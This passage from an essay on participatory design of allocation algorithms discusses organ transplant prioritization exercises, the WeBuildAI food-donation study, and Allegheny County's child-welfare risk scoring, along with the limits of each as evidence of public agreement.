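The lung exercise is also an example of asking about a criterion directly. Participants compared six factors two at a time and rated how much more important one was than the other, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). The organizers combined the answers into weights. When each group of participants counted equally, priority for patients under 18 received the largest weight, 22 percent, followed by survival at 19 percent. Urgency and the difficulty of finding a biological match each received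 18 percent. In its own round, the committee responsible for lung policy had given urgency 27 percent and survival 10 percent.

Answers like these are far better evidence of what people think of the criterion than a count of complaints, but they do not amount to public agreement. Only 196 people took part, and they spent eight minutes on average. Alcorn warns the committee that the exercise was not a public opinion survey. Larkin (2022), in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*, reports a similar exercise in which 431 people put medical urgency first and nearness to the donor last. But 65 percent were professionals at transplant hospitals, 10 percent were patients, and 1 percent came from the general public or other groups.

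The committees also chose the factors beforehand and made the decisions afterwards. OPTN (2022) describes the kidney results as helping to inform the committees' discussions, and OPTN (2025) reports that the committee was still working on the weights in January 2025.

A fixed list of factors can keep people from stating the criterion they hold. One participant in the lung exercise objected to choosing between urgency and survival, because they cared about how much longer a patient would survive with a transplant than without one. None of the comparisons offered this criterion, which is Elster's principle of greatest gain. Writing about San Francisco's school assignment, Robertson and Salehi warn that relying too heavily on preferences collected this way can create a "facade of democracy". They suggest that people also discuss which factors belong on the list.

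Weights are also hard to judge without seeing how they would affect patients. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* describes a program that simulates a year of kidney allocation in about 15 seconds instead of more than six hours. Committee members could use a website to explore the results of thousands of possible policies. Patients and the public would need something similar to know what they were agreeing to.

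### Letting people build the rule

Lee, Kusbit, Kahng and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, gave participants more direct control. The researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that sends donated food to organizations serving people in need. Staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organizations each helped build the algorithm that would recommend where a donation should go.

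Each participant first built a personal model for choosing who should receive a donation. A program learned one model from the participant's comparisons of pairs of possible recipients, and the participant wrote another as a set of scoring rules. They then picked the model that represented them better. For every donation, each person's model ranks the eligible organizations and gives more points to those it ranks higher. The algorithm adds up the points and shows the top 12 organizations to a human dispatcher, who decides where the donation goes.

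Participants also decided how much each group's models should count. On average, they gave 46 percent of the voting power to staff, 24 percent to recipient organizations, 19 percent to volunteers and 11 percent to donors. Even donors thought donors should have the least say, or no more than any other group.

The researchers tested the resulting algorithm on records of 1,760 past donations. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every organization gets the same number of donations and 100 if one gets them all. The index was 68 for the staff's actual decisions and 42 for the algorithm. With the algorithm, the half of the organizations that received least would have gotten about 20 percent of the donations instead of 5 percent, and the typical trip would have been slightly shorter.

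Every participant's model included both need and efficiency, but staff gave much more weight to travel time and to how recently an organization had received food than other participants did. The top 12 often did not include any group's first choice, so a rule built from everyone's views, like Chugunova and Luhan's algorithm built from survey weights, could produce results that nobody would have picked.

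How people were asked also affected their answers. One manager's written rules favored poor areas, but when she compared actual pairs, she thought about daily operations and gave more weight to travel time. She chose the model based on her comparisons. It is not obvious whether her rules or her comparisons reflected her fairness criterion.

Some people who had helped build the algorithm accepted it for reasons other than agreement with its rule. One volunteer cared most about poverty, income and access to food, and was troubled that the staff gave these less weight. She still called the algorithm "fair" because everyone had created it together, though her trust in the organization fell. A donor thought it fair because he had come to trust the researchers. A man from a recipient organization said he was okay with adding up points because he didn't know what the alternative would be. A designer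 who looked only at approval ratings would have counted all three as supporting the rule.

*WeBuildAI* was also a small study, with fifteen people completing the main sessions. Their views were not sharply opposed, and the researchers had not yet tried the algorithm on new donations. The researchers had not included the people who eat the food, partly because recipient organizations often lack reliable contact details for them.

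Official consultations can also miss the views of the people affected. Since 2016, the child welfare office of Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a program that scores families for the risk of child maltreatment. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examined the county's documents and found that the "external stakeholders" it named included its own staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge. The documents do not show the county considering or rejecting what affected families told researchers in work published in 2019. *The Right to AI* warns that people tire of consultations that change nothing. Families who stop answering for that reason will look much like families with no complaint in the records.
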